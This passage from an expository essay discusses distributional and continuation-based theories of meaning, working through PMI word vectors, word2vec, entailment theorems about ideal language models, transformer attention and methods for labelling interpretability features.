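Here P(w, c) is the share of all pairs that consist of word w with context c, P(w) is the share that include w, and P(c) is the share that include c. "Tea" is in 30% of the pairs and "drink" in 36%, so by chance they would occur together in 10.8%. They occur together in 20%, which is 1.85 times as often, so their PMI is log₂ 1.85, or 0.89. A PMI of 1 means that a pair is twice as common as it would be by chance. Brunila and LaViolette compare PMI to Firth's description of collocation as an "order of mutual expectancy".

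"Brick" and "hot" occur together 4 times, when chance predicts 11.2, so their PMI is negative, about −1.49. "Tea" and "wall" never occur together, which makes their PMI minus infinity. The usual remedy is to set all negative values to zero. This loses some information, since the text did suggest that bricks are seldom hot. But in a small sample, a missing pair may be missing only by accident. After this step, the vectors are:

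| | drink | hot | wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0 |
| coffee | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0 |
| brick | 0 | 0 | 1.32 |

"Coffee" occurs with "drink" more often than with "hot", yet "hot" now has the larger value, because "hot" is rarer in the table as a whole.

The last step compares the vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

To get u · v, we multiply the matching numbers in the two vectors and add the results. Then we divide by both vectors' lengths, so that a common word doesn't seem similar to everything just because its numbers are large. For "tea" and "coffee", this gives about 0.69/0.86, or 0.80. For "tea" and "brick", it gives 0, because the two words have no positive value in the same column. With raw counts, the results would have been 0.97 and 0.05.

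PMI can exaggerate the association between rare words. If two words each occur in only one of the hundred pairs, and it is the same pair, their PMI is log₂ 100, or about 6.6. That is five times the value for "brick" and "wall", even though it is based on a single co-occurrence. Researchers therefore often ignore very rare words or reduce their weight.

Real tables have tens of thousands of rows and columns, so researchers often compress them. An early and influential method, latent semantic analysis, counted how often each word occurred in each document and then reduced each word to a few hundred numbers. *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (Lake and Murphy, 2021) reports that its inventors trained it on 4.6 million words, and that it then got a passing score on part of an English test for foreign students.

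### What word2vec learns

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published word2vec, which learns vectors by predicting words, without building a table of counts. One version predicts a missing word from the words on either side, and another, skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) gives the example of a network with 10,000 units for the words in its vocabulary but only 300 in the layer between input and output. After training, the weights that connect a word to those 300 units serve as its vector.

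In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that a standard form of skip-gram is closely related to PMI. In that form, the program makes several decoys for every real pair by keeping the word and picking a context at random, with common contexts more likely to be picked. It then adjusts the vectors to distinguish the real pairs from the decoys.

We can see the connection in the tea example. With five decoys for each real pair, the 30 pairs that include "tea" produce 150 decoys. About 54 of these will pair "tea" with "drink", since "drink" makes up 36% of the contexts. There are 20 real pairs of "tea" and "drink", so the best estimate of the chance that such a pair is real is 20/74, or 0.27. The network makes this estimate from x, the product of the word's vector and the context's vector, by the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). To get 0.27, x has to be the natural logarithm of 20/54, which is about −0.99.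 This is the PMI of "tea" and "drink" in natural logarithms, 0.62, minus the logarithm of 5, which is 1.61. In general, with k decoys for each real pair,

**w** · **c** = PMI(w, c) − log k.

So training adjusts the word vectors and context vectors to make their products reproduce a PMI table with the same amount subtracted from every cell. Mathematicians call this factorising the table. The match is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions and the program chooses decoys in proportion to how common the contexts are. Vectors with fewer dimensions give an approximation, which can be useful because it smooths out chance variation in the counts.

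Levy and Goldberg's result shows that learning by prediction doesn't by itself give a network more information than counting does. This form of skip-gram uses the same unordered word pairs as the table. The result doesn't extend to a language model that predicts the next word from all the preceding text, because such a model also uses word order and distant words, which the table doesn't record.

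### What the vectors capture and miss

Word vectors are fairly good at predicting which words people find similar. Lake and Murphy cite comparisons in which the correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.84, depending on the set of words. But a word's nearest neighbours can be related to it without being similar in meaning. In latent semantic analysis, the nearest neighbours of "dog" include "barked", "leash" and "kennel". A word2vec model trained on 630 billion words gives "puppy", "pet", "beagle" and "cat", which are much closer in meaning. The training text seems to matter as well as the method, since another model of the same type, trained on film subtitles, gave "elephant" a mixed set of neighbours like those from latent semantic analysis.

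Opposites are a harder problem. People drink hot tea and cold tea, take hot and cold baths, and complain that their soup is too hot or too cold. With a narrow window, "hot" and "cold" share many neighbours, so their vectors can be close despite their opposite meanings. Harris said that two words are synonyms if they have almost the same environments, apart mainly from sentences that contain both, and "hot" and "cold" come close to meeting this test. A wider window would help, since people blow on their soup when it is hot and send it back when it is cold. The words' full distributions may therefore differ quite clearly, even if a two-word window misses most of the difference.

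A word with several senses gets only one vector. The vector for "bank" combines its river and money senses, and the more common sense influences it more. Newer models avoid much of this problem by computing a separate vector for each sentence the word appears in. When Lake and Murphy gave one of them "She swims toward the bank", its vector for "bank" was closer to "shore" than to "treasury".

Similarity also doesn't show what follows from what. If Rex is a dog, Rex is an animal, but not the other way round. The cosine of "dog" and "animal" is the same in either order, so it can't represent this difference. Some of the missing information may still be in the vectors. Lake and Murphy note that researchers have trained separate programs on word vectors to recognise relations such as part and whole, or a kind and the broader class it belongs to. The limitation is then in the cosine, but the success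 of those programs isn't in itself evidence for a theory that explains meaning by closeness.

Adding up word vectors doesn't produce the meaning of a sentence. "The angry dog bit a sleeping snake" and "A sleeping dog bit the angry snake" contain the same words, so they get the same sum. People also seldom write down what everyone knows, such as that tea is wet, so co-occurrence counts may contain less evidence of this than of a tea merchant's slogan.

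### What people do with words

Lake and Murphy make a broader criticism. As psychologists, they want to know whether word vectors could be a theory of what people have in their heads when they know a word. Matching human judgements of similarity isn't enough, because people rarely use words to judge similarity. Someone looking at a farmyard has to know what sheep and goats look like to say which animals are there, and a diagram that correctly places "sheep" close to "goat" doesn't tell her this.

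They list five things that knowledge of a word should help a person do:

- describe what she sees, as in "That knife is dirty"
- choose words that express what she wants, such as "I was hoping for a butter knife"
- respond to a request by picking up a knife and not a spoon
- make and understand new combinations, such as "apartment dog"
- change her beliefs when someone tells her that dolphins are mammals

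Lake and Murphy think people can do these things because a word gives them access to a concept, which connects with perception, action and everything else they know. In one of their examples, Marjorie tells Todd that she can't come to a reception because of Fred, and adds that Fred is her dog. Todd understands that Fred needs feeding and letting out, though she mentions neither. Harman similarly holds that conceptual roles include links to perception and action, but Lake and Murphy use these links to explain what people do, rather than what makes their thoughts meaningful.

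Lake and Murphy mainly tested models from 2018 and 2019, and later systems have met several of these demands, at least in their behaviour. Current chatbots can describe a photograph of a dinner table, follow many written requests, and explain what an apartment dog might be. They can use a new fact for the rest of a conversation, but this doesn't normally change their weights, so the fact may be lost afterwards unless the software stores it. It is least clear whether they can choose words to express their own goals, because a program that asks an airline for a flight from New York to Miami is usually doing so for a user who wants to go there.

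These successes don't show that Lake and Murphy were wrong about word vectors. The systems that describe photographs learned from images as well as text, and Lake and Murphy had recommended that kind of connection with perception. The progress with requests and new combinations counts against them more, because models trained only on text and sample conversations managed much of it. But Lake and Murphy also said that a model could do everything on the list and still not understand words as people do.

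Durt doesn't think sensors would help, because a camera only gives the model more numbers to relate to its other numbers, and so more co-text. But human eyes also send the brain only signals, so Durt needs to explain why signals from an eye belong to a wider context and signals from a camera don't. Durt would presumably answer that people already live and act in a world that matters to them, but that answer doesn't depend on what a camera provides.

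### Discovering a meaning and defining it

Word vectors can be useful whether a word's distribution is only evidence of its meaning or, as Sahlgren argues, the meaning itself. Grindrod and colleagues also mention that the models may merely imitate some effects of meaning. They leave the question open to examine what would follow if distribution determined meaning.

Harris seems to have moved between these positions. In 1954 he described meaning and distribution as correlated, which suggests that they are different things. By 1991, on Brunila and LaViolette's reading, he held that the form of language constitutes its particular meanings. One of his reasons was that linguists can't state meanings from outside language, because any symbols they use need explaining in ordinary words. This is a good reason not to rely on an independent list of meanings, but it doesn't show that meaning is only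 distribution, since a person can also explain "brick" by pointing at one.

Word distributions change for reasons that seem to have nothing to do with meaning. During a long heatwave, people might write mostly about iced tea, and the PMI of "tea" and "hot" would fall. It would be strange to say that "tea" had changed meaning. Someone who identifies meaning with distribution could reply that only lasting patterns count, but she would then need to say how long they must last and in whose writing. She would also have to choose a window size, since windows of two and fifty words give different vectors. Engineers choose whichever setting works best for the task, which is reasonable when building a tool but an odd way to find out what a word means.

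Holism is also a problem, because each value in a PMI table depends on the totals. Suppose we add another 100 pairs to the example, all of them "brick" with "wall". The counts for "tea" and "coffee" stay the same, but the total is now 200, so each of their positive values goes up by exactly 1. Their vectors become (1.89, 1.25, 0) and (1.57, 1.74, 0), and their cosine rises from 0.80 to 0.97. On the view that distribution is meaning, adding text about brick walls has made "tea" and "coffee" closer in meaning.

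Grindrod and colleagues distinguish two kinds of instability to answer this sort of worry. In absolute instability, the positions of words change, which doesn't matter if the distances between them stay in proportion. In differential instability, the relative distances change too, as they do between "tea" and "coffee" here. They built two small language models and observed both kinds of change as they added text. They concluded that a word's stability is roughly proportional to how often and how consistently people use it. If they are right, the jump from 0.80 to 0.97 is mostly due to the tiny table, and new text would barely move common words in a large collection.

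That is a reasonable answer to the fear that every new sentence changes the whole language, but it works less well for rare words, whose vectors depend on a handful of sentences. A lexicographer who uses vectors as evidence can say that she doesn't yet know much about such a word, and wait for more examples. Someone who identifies meaning with distribution has to say that the word's meaning is itself unstable, even if the few people who use it all know exactly what it refers to, say a particular part of a loom.

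## Continuation: meaning as what a text leads to

Most sentences are too rare for anyone to count their neighbours, but a language model can assign probabilities to whatever might follow one. This suggests another statistical account of meaning, in which the meaning of a text x is its continuation distribution, the function that assigns to every possible continuation y the probability P(y | x) that y comes next. On this account, texts with similar distributions have similar meanings.

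Suppose that only three continuations are possible:

| | "Take an umbrella." | "The match is off." | "Try again tomorrow." |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is raining." | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| "Rain is falling." | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "The shop is shut." | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A simple way to compare two rows is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

d(x, x′) = ½ Σ |P(y | x) − P(y | x′)|, summed over all continuations y.

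For the two sentences about rain, the distance is ½(0.1 + 0.1 + 0), or 0.1. For "It is raining" and "The shop is shut", it is ½(0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6), or 0.6. The distance is 0 when two rows are identical and 1 when they have no continuation in common.

### Sampling what comes next

A real text has far too many continuations to list. Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, therefore used samples. To compare two sentences, they had a language model write 20 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long. The model then scored all forty as continuations of the first sentence and again as continuations of the second. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens would give long continuations tiny scores, so for a continuation of m tokens they used

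score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p₁ is the probability of the first token, and so on. The distance between the sentences is the average difference between the logarithms of the two scores. A continuation that scores 0.2 after one sentence and 0.1 after the other adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the sum.

Liu and colleagues compared these distances with people's ratings of how similar pairs of sentences are. Over seven sets of sentences, the average correlation was 0.49 for GPT-2, a small early model, and 0.67 for a model with 33 billion weights. A system trained specifically to judge similarity reached 0.76. With Falcon-7B, looking only at the next token gave a correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.66 for longer continuations, partly because a word like "The" is likely to start the next sentence whatever the last one was about. On one set of sentences, a version of the total variation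 distance gave 0.51, compared with 0.71 for the logarithmic distance.

The method also works for pictures if the model accepts them. On pairs of photographs, the correlation with human ratings was 0.81. The model tended to describe photographs but continue captions unpredictably, so a photograph and its caption differ in meaning by this definition. Adding an instruction to describe the image raised the correlation for photographs and captions from 0.57 to 0.68.

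Punctuation causes a similar problem. "The dog ate the bone" might continue with "in the garden", but once it has a full stop, a new sentence has to follow, though few people would say the meaning has changed. Adding missing full stops raised GPT-2's average from 0.42 to 0.49. Translation is a harder case, because "It is raining" usually leads to more English and "Il pleut" to more French, so they have almost no likely continuations in common. To count an English continuation and its French translation as the same, we would need to know already which sentences match, which is the problem Field's measure had with "salt" and "sel". Liu and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by claiming only to describe meaning from the model's perspective.

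### Ordering texts by entailment

Like the cosine of two word vectors, this distance is the same in either order, so it can't show that "Cody, the neighbour's dog, is barking" entails "A dog is barking" and not the reverse. To represent this, Liu and colleagues say that one text's meaning contains another's if every continuation scores at least as high after the first text as after the second. The scores don't have to add up to one, as ordinary probabilities do. If they did, a higher score for one continuation would require a lower score for another, and neither text's meaning could contain the other's.

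Exact containment never happens with these scores, so the test measures how close a pair of sentences comes to it. For each continuation, it takes the lower of the two sentences' scores, and then it checks which sentence's scores are closer to these lower scores overall. The test treats that sentence as contained in the other, and so as entailed by it.

The method uses this direction because anything that follows from "A dog is barking" also follows from the sentence about Cody. For example, "Therefore, I can't sleep" is a natural continuation of both. But "The dog's name is Spot" suits only the more general sentence, so the method assumes that people write down consequences often enough to outweigh such cases.

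Liu and colleagues tested this on pairs in which people had already judged that one sentence entails the other, so the method only had to choose the direction. With a model of 13 billion weights, it was right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is some evidence that continuations carry information about the direction of entailment, but because every pair included an entailment, the test can't show whether the method would recognise one.

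For single words the order is reversed, so the more general word should contain the more specific one. The researchers scored whole passages with each word in place. "The dog is barking" remains acceptable if "animal" replaces "dog". But "Any dog is an animal" remains true if "German shepherd" replaces "dog", and not if "creature" does. Sentences like the first seem to be more common, since the test did 13 to 18 percentage points better than chance on 166 word pairs.

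### Texts as points in a web of extensions

Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos (2021), in *An enriched category theory of language*, give a more abstract version of the idea. They treat texts as the objects of a category, a mathematical structure made of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from a text to a longer one is labelled with the probability of that extension. Suppose "It is" extends to "It is raining" with probability 0.1, and this extends to "It is raining hard" with probability 0.2. Then "It is" extends to "It is raining hard" with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Taking negative logarithms turns these probabilities into one-way distances that add up along a path, with likelier extensions closer.

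So far the category records only which texts go together. To represent meaning, the theory replaces each text with a function that gives its probability of extending to each other text. These functions form a second category, which has its own counterparts of "and", "or" and "if … then". The replacement loses no information because, by the Yoneda lemma, an object's relations to all the objects in its category are enough to identify it.

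This is an elegant way to state the contextual thesis, but it isn't an argument for it, since the lemma holds for every category, including the whole numbers ordered by size. The list of numbers at least as large as 5 (5, 6, 7 and so on) distinguishes 5 from every other number, but it doesn't tell us what numbers are. Similarly, a text's extensions may identify it among all texts, but we would need a further reason to think they are its meaning.

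### A theorem about truthful speakers

Someone with a perfect language model would know how likely every text is, but might not know which sentences entail which. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that the probabilities are enough if speakers behave in certain ways. They began with speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. For these speakers, x entails y exactly when

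p(xy) = p(xx),

where p(xy) is the probability of saying x and then y.

Suppose a language has only the sentences "John has a cat", "John has two cats" and "John is a man". A third of its speakers think John has no cats, a third think he has one, and a third think he has two. Everyone thinks he is a man. Only speakers in the last group say "John has two cats", and they choose among three sentences each time. So the probability of saying "John has two cats" and then "John has a cat" is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27. Saying "John has two cats" twice has the same probability, as the theorem requires.

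The equation fails in the other direction. The probability of "John has a cat" followed by itself is 1/3 × (1/2)² + 1/3 × (1/3)², or about 0.12. The probability of "John has a cat" followed by "John has two cats" is 1/27, or about 0.04, because some of the people who would repeat the first sentence don't believe the second.

Real people don't pick truths at random, so the main theorem uses speakers who follow the advice of the philosopher Paul Grice to be informative without saying too much. Such a speaker is more likely to say a sentence the more it tells the listener and the less effort it takes. If x entails y, then for these speakers

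p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ marks the end of the text. Once the speaker has said x, adding y tells the listener nothing new, and neither does stopping. The ratio on the left therefore depends only on how much effort it takes to say y instead of stopping. So does the ratio on the right, because repeating y tells the listener nothing either.

The original theorem also held that the equation is true only when x entails y. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports an erratum under which the equation can also be true when y nearly contradicts x.

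Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen calculated that estimating the probabilities by counting would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly what OpenAI used for its 2020 model GPT-3, and ten million times as many for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but people seldom say the same thing twice in a row, so training does little to make its estimates of p(yy) accurate. The test did work to some extent on an artificial language with seven utterances.

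A further theorem makes almost no assumptions about speakers. It shows that the probabilities of texts determine which sentences entail which, provided that any change in the entailments would change the probability of at least one text. That condition seems safe for any language people actually use. The theorem doesn't provide a method for working out the entailments, and there might not be one that a computer could carry out. The entailments also wouldn't reveal what the sentences are about, since "two dogs" entails "a dog" just as "two cats" entails "a cat".

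### The test comes out backwards

In the 2024 paper, Merrill and colleagues tested the main theorem's equation on real language models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Meta's Llama. They subtracted the logarithm of the right-hand ratio from the logarithm of the left-hand one. According to the theory, pairs in which x entails y should score about zero, and other pairs should usually score higher.

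The scores separated entailed pairs from the rest better than chance, but entailed sentences were more likely to follow, not less likely as the theory predicted. Removing contradictions from the comparison gave broadly the same result. The reversed test generally worked better for models that were better at predicting text, so weak models don't seem to explain the reversal. But pairs that depended on "and" and "or", and most of those that depended on numbers, fitted the original theory.

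To find out why, the researchers searched books, news, reviews and other text for sentences that already followed from the five sentences before them. The proportion ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in one collection of news stories. They roughly estimated that speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence less than once in 10,000 sentences. About 44% of the examples were repetitions. One reviewer complained that his beer had come with a lemon in it, then added that it was a lemon and not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as a sentence in a restaurant review that called the oysters disappointing after the reviewer had listed what was wrong with them.

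People might repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. Merrill and colleagues worked out a version of the test that allows for this, but its results were also reversed. They think a more promising account is that writers often give both an explanation and its conclusion because the explanation makes the conclusion easier to take in. This account is still a sketch and doesn't yet explain why "and" and "or" are different. They also accept that the models might be estimating the probabilities badly.

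These results support the claim that text contains information about entailment. But the pattern was the reverse of what the theory of informative speakers predicts, and the researchers discovered this only because people had already labelled the pairs. Without those labels, anyone relying on the theory would have called many entailed pairs unrelated. The results also fit Liu and colleagues' assumption that people often write down the consequences of what they have just said, which is nearly the opposite of the assumption behind the 2022 theorem.

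### What text alone can't settle

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, an earlier paper by Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), gives a reason for pessimism. It considers a learner who can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given piece of text. Programmers often write such information into their code as assertions, for example that x equals 3 at a certain point.

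This learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic. She goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until she finds one with the same value as her expression, and uses that string's position to represent the value. Two expressions then get the same number exactly when they have the same value.

The method can fail when values depend on context. Suppose a language contains a name for a secret number, which may be infinite, and sentences of the form "n is less than the secret number". The learner asks about 5, then 100, then a million, and each time the sentence is true. She still can't tell whether the secret number is infinite or a million and one. Wherever she stops, some finite number fits all the answers and would make her wrong about a later case. The paper proves that no procedure with finitely many questions works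 for every language of this kind.

The 2021 result doesn't conflict with the 2022 theorem, which assumes exact probabilities for every text, whereas the learner in the 2021 result has to stop after finitely many questions. The 2021 result also requires that she never make a mistake. People wouldn't meet that standard either if they had only the same answers, as with the woman whose use of "blue" so far fits more than one meaning. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect English to be harder to learn from text than code.

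Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, set a different kind of limit, on recovering what a speaker intends. They measure a listener's uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If M is the intended meaning, U the words and C the context, then

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The term on the left is how uncertain the meaning is to someone who has only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when they also have the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context removes.

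Suppose "It's raining" is equally likely to be a request to bring in the washing, an excuse for being late, a reason to cancel a picnic or small talk. The words alone then leave two bits of uncertainty. If the situation always makes the intention clear, the context supplies both bits. With N possible meanings, the probability p of guessing correctly from the words can't be higher than

1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(N − 1),

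where H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. With four equally likely meanings, the best possible value of p is 0.25. Training on more text can't improve on this, because the information isn't in the sentence.

A continuation distribution depends only on the text, so the limit applies to it, just as it applies to a person who finds the sentence on a scrap of paper. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context, and a model that reads the whole conversation has more information than one that reads a single line. The result also concerns what speakers mean by a sentence rather than what the sentence itself means.

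### Likely to be written and likely to be true

Field's definition of conceptual role also used conditional probabilities, but his measured how confident a thinker is that a sentence is true, not how likely someone is to write it next. An example in Merrill and colleagues' paper shows how much these two probabilities can differ.

| After "I have two cats" | How likely is it to be true? | How likely is it to come next? |
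|---|---|---|
| "I have a cat." | Certain | Very unlikely |
| "I don't have a cat." | Impossible | Very unlikely |
| "One is orange." | Uncertain | Fairly likely |

People seldom write "I have a cat" here because the reader already knows it. "One is orange" is less certain, which is partly why it is worth writing. We therefore can't tell from a continuation's rarity whether it is obvious or absurd, and the erratum to the 2022 theorem deals with a similar confusion. The finding that entailed sentences are often more likely to follow doesn't remove the difference. Writers end a review with a conclusion worth stating, as in the oyster review, and leave out what is already obvious.

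Alternative continuations also have to share a total probability of one. Given that I have two cats, "I have a cat" and "I have a pet" can both be certain, but as possible next sentences they split the total with each other and with every other way of saying the same thing. Writers also continue with questions, jokes and apologies, which aren't true or false.

Field's probabilities belong to one thinker, while a language model's combine those of many writers. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen model the probability of a text as an average over everything its writer might believe. Believers in astrology and sceptics could continue "Mercury is in retrograde" differently, and the model's probabilities will reflect how often each group writes about it.

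Someone who identifies meaning with continuation could reply that the meaning is the whole function, which covers long continuations as well as short ones. After "I have two cats. Is it true that I have a cat?", a good model gives a high probability to "Yes". So we may be able to get something close to Field's measure from the function by asking the right questions. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they added "This sentence implies" to each sentence before sampling, and the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.78 for one model.

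This is a good reply to the charge that continuations leave out truth. But the probability of "Yes" still only measures how likely people are to write it. If most writers believed a popular myth, a model that predicted them perfectly would give "Yes" a high probability when asked whether the myth was true. Field's thinker could also believe the myth, so his measure captures what somebody takes to be true rather than what is true. That is still closer to what we want from a theory of thought than a measure of what people tend to write.

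### Whether meaning is the production of more language

The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz makes a stronger claim in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, an essay from May 2026. According to the magazine's introduction, he holds that meaning comes from language's role in producing further language, imagery and eventually coordinated human action, not from establishing facts about the world. He argues that a language model can learn to talk even though it has never seen red and has information only about where "red" tends to appear in relation to words like "blood" and "firetruck".

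Barenholtz imagines someone who finds clay tablets in a lost language and works out an algorithm that predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. We would be impressed, but we would still want to know what the symbols mean. He thinks language models put us in the same position with our own language, and that the answer to what our words mean lies in what they produce.

The success of language models shows that a system can continue text well without any direct contact with what the text describes. But the models learned from people who were mostly trying to say something true or useful, and Merrill and colleagues' theorems depend on this. On their account, writers rarely follow "I have two cats" with "I don't have a cat" because they believe the first sentence and the second would contradict it. If the patterns in text exist partly because writers describe the world, a model's ability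 to copy those patterns is poor evidence that describing things is no part of what text does.

The difference between what people write and what is true is also a problem for the claim. Suppose people in two towns have always written the same things about their local bridge, including "The bridge is safe", but one of the bridges has a hidden crack. The sentence has the same continuations in both towns, but it is true only in the town with the sound bridge. If meaning were only a matter of producing language, the meaning of the sentence would not explain why the crack makes it false.

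Barenholtz can point out that his account includes action as well as language. People drive across the bridge because of what they have read, and in one town it eventually collapses under them. Including action makes the view more plausible and brings it closer to Harman's conceptual roles, which include relations to things in the world. But the argument from language models then supports much less of the view. A model trained only on text shows that words can lead to more words, but not that we could explain how words guide people across a bridge without mentioning the bridge.

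## How a state inside a neural network gets its role

A language model computes its continuations from vectors inside the network. Someone who explains meaning by conceptual role would want to know what produces each vector and what that vector changes. Researchers can record and alter these vectors one at a time, which is far harder to do with brain states.

### One word on its way through

In "The robber reached the bank," the word "bank" starts with the same fixed vector that it would have in a sentence about a river, plus some numbers for its position. Attention then changes this vector layer by layer. Grindrod (2026) explains in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* that the network multiplies every word's vector by three tables of weights to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update "bank", it multiplies the query for "bank" by the key for each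 word to give each word a score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to average the words' values.

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, one for rivers and one for money, and "bank" started at (1, 1). Suppose also that the scores, leaving out "the", were 2 for "robber", 0 for "reached" and 1 for "bank" itself. The network raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the three words' values are (0, 2), (0, 0) and (1, 1), the weighted average is (0.24, 1.58). Adding this to the old vector moves "bank" to (1.24, 2.58), towards money. If "swimmer" replaced "robber", with the same score but a value of (2, 0), "bank" would move to (2.58, 1.24), towards rivers.

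Vectors in real networks have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to a clear concept such as money. A transformer layer runs several attention operations in parallel, and each is called a head. BERT-base, an early transformer, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each.

The vector for "bank" affects the output directly if "bank" is the last word so far. Otherwise it affects the output indirectly, through the vectors of later words, which incorporate information from it.

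### Fixed meanings and meanings in a sentence

Grindrod works out what theory of meaning this design would amount to if the network does interpret sentences and the context-specific vectors are its interpretations. Philosophers disagree about how much of what a speaker says comes from the fixed meanings of her words. Suppose someone paints a plant's brown leaves green. "The leaves are green" may be true if a decorator says it and false if a botanist does. Semantic minimalists say the sentence still has one literal meaning. Contextualists say any word's contribution can vary with the occasion, and radical contextualists add that a fixed word meaning is the wrong sort of thing to be part of what anybody says. Eliminativists go further and deny that words have fixed meanings at all.

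Grindrod places the transformer between these positions. Attention changes practically every word's vector, whether or not the word itself requires it, as a contextualist would expect. But the network also has a fixed vector for each word, of the same type as the output vector. This similarity proves little, since two vectors of the same type can represent unrelated things. Grindrod's better evidence is that the fixed vectors already reflect meaning. In BERT, the nearest neighbours of "horse" include "horses", "dog", "cattle" and "cow", as well as "bike".

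The neighbours of "rock" include "stone" and "boulder" but also "pop" and "punk". Most philosophers would say that "rock" is two words with one spelling, whereas "book" is one word with related senses, since it can refer to a physical object or to the story in it. The transformer treats both cases the same way. It starts with one vector for each spelling and shifts it according to context.

The design has no obvious place for the meaning of a whole sentence. The vectors for "Birds fly" change when "London is the capital of England" comes before it, though the sentence seems to mean the same thing. A conceptual role theorist also needs something that stays the same across both texts, because a role is a pattern of links that holds across many situations. The vector for "fly" in one text is only one event in that pattern.

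In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) investigated what the fixed vectors contain. They used a program to sort all 50,265 of these vectors from the model RoBERTa-base into 200 clusters. They set aside 74 clusters, mostly of symbols and word fragments. Another 67 contained words that were clearly related in meaning, such as words for family relations, smells, body parts or Halloween figures.

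They then compared the clusters with people's ratings of words. One cluster included "horrible", "disgusting" and "terrible", and 340 of its words had ratings for pleasantness. Of these, 117 were rated between 2 and 3, near the unpleasant end of the scale, compared with about 22 expected in a random sample. Of the 200 clusters, 27 had an unusual spread of pleasantness ratings and 60 had an unusual spread of ratings for concreteness, which is how far a word refers to something people can perceive. Grindrod and Grindrod warn that a cluster might reflect another property that correlates with the one they measured. Even so, the results are evidence against an eliminativist account of this model, on which the fixed vectors are only placeholders.

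### Three ways to label a feature

Researchers also try to say what parts of a network's activity mean. They call such a part a feature, which may be a single unit or a direction in the space of vectors. Because a model can have many thousands of features, researchers usually get a second language model to write the labels. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compare three kinds of evidence for a label:

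- **Inputs.** Researchers run a large collection of text through the network, pick out the passages that activate the feature most, and ask what they have in common.
- **Outputs.** They multiply the feature's vector by the table that the network uses to turn its last vector into scores for words. This shows which words the feature would promote if it acted on the output directly.
- **Intervention.** They hold the feature at a high value while the network processes ordinary text, and record which words' scores change most.

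The inputs that activate a feature can suggest a different role from the outputs it promotes. One feature was active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, which suggests a label like "business competition", but when active it promoted the concept of war. We need both facts to see that it promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

A conceptual role theorist should expect this, because a role includes both what leads to a state and what the state leads to. For "and", the introduction rule covers the first and the elimination rule covers the second. A researcher who had only the input label would miss the feature's effect, and one who had only the output label might expect the feature to be active in an account of a battle.

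Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well labels described both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. In the input test, a language model used the label to write some sentences that should activate the feature and some that shouldn't. For units in a version of Llama 3.1, labels from inputs passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for labels from outputs and 74% for labels from intervention. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued phrases like "I think", then did the same with two random features. Another model picked which of the three sets of text fitted the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one set of features in Google's Gemma 2, labels from inputs succeeded 49.2% of the time, labels from outputs 56.5% and labels from intervention 54.9%. Labels that combined these kinds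 of evidence generally did best.

These scores leave much unexplained. Amplifying a feature can also push the network into states it would not normally enter, so some of the effects may not be part of the feature's usual role.

### Readable information and used information

A state can carry information that the network never uses. Suppose that a state consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*, and that the rest of the network receives only

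3*a* + 0*b*.

If *b* is 1 whenever the text is about rain and 0 otherwise, a researcher can tell from *b* whether the text is about rain. But the network multiplies *b* by zero, so changing *b* would not change what the network does.

Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a small program trained to recover a fact from recorded states. As Baker and colleagues point out, a successful probe shows only that the information is there in a form that something could use. Comparing the patterns of similarity in two systems shows no more than this. A probe can also fail when the information is present. The signals leaving the eye contain enough to identify an object, since the brain does so, but a simple probe couldn't identify the object from them.

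The clusters in RoBERTa are evidence that information about meaning can be read from the model. Grindrod and Grindrod conclude that language models require a store of word meanings, but to show this they would have to alter the stored information and find that the model's performance suffered.

In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that a relation between two vectors represents a relation between things only if some operation in the network uses it. A researcher can measure the distance between any two vectors, but many networks never calculate it. Mallory thinks attention heads make such relations usable because they compare vectors by multiplying them together. However, they compare queries with keys, which are transformed copies of the vectors, so the relation a head uses may differ from the distance a researcher measures.

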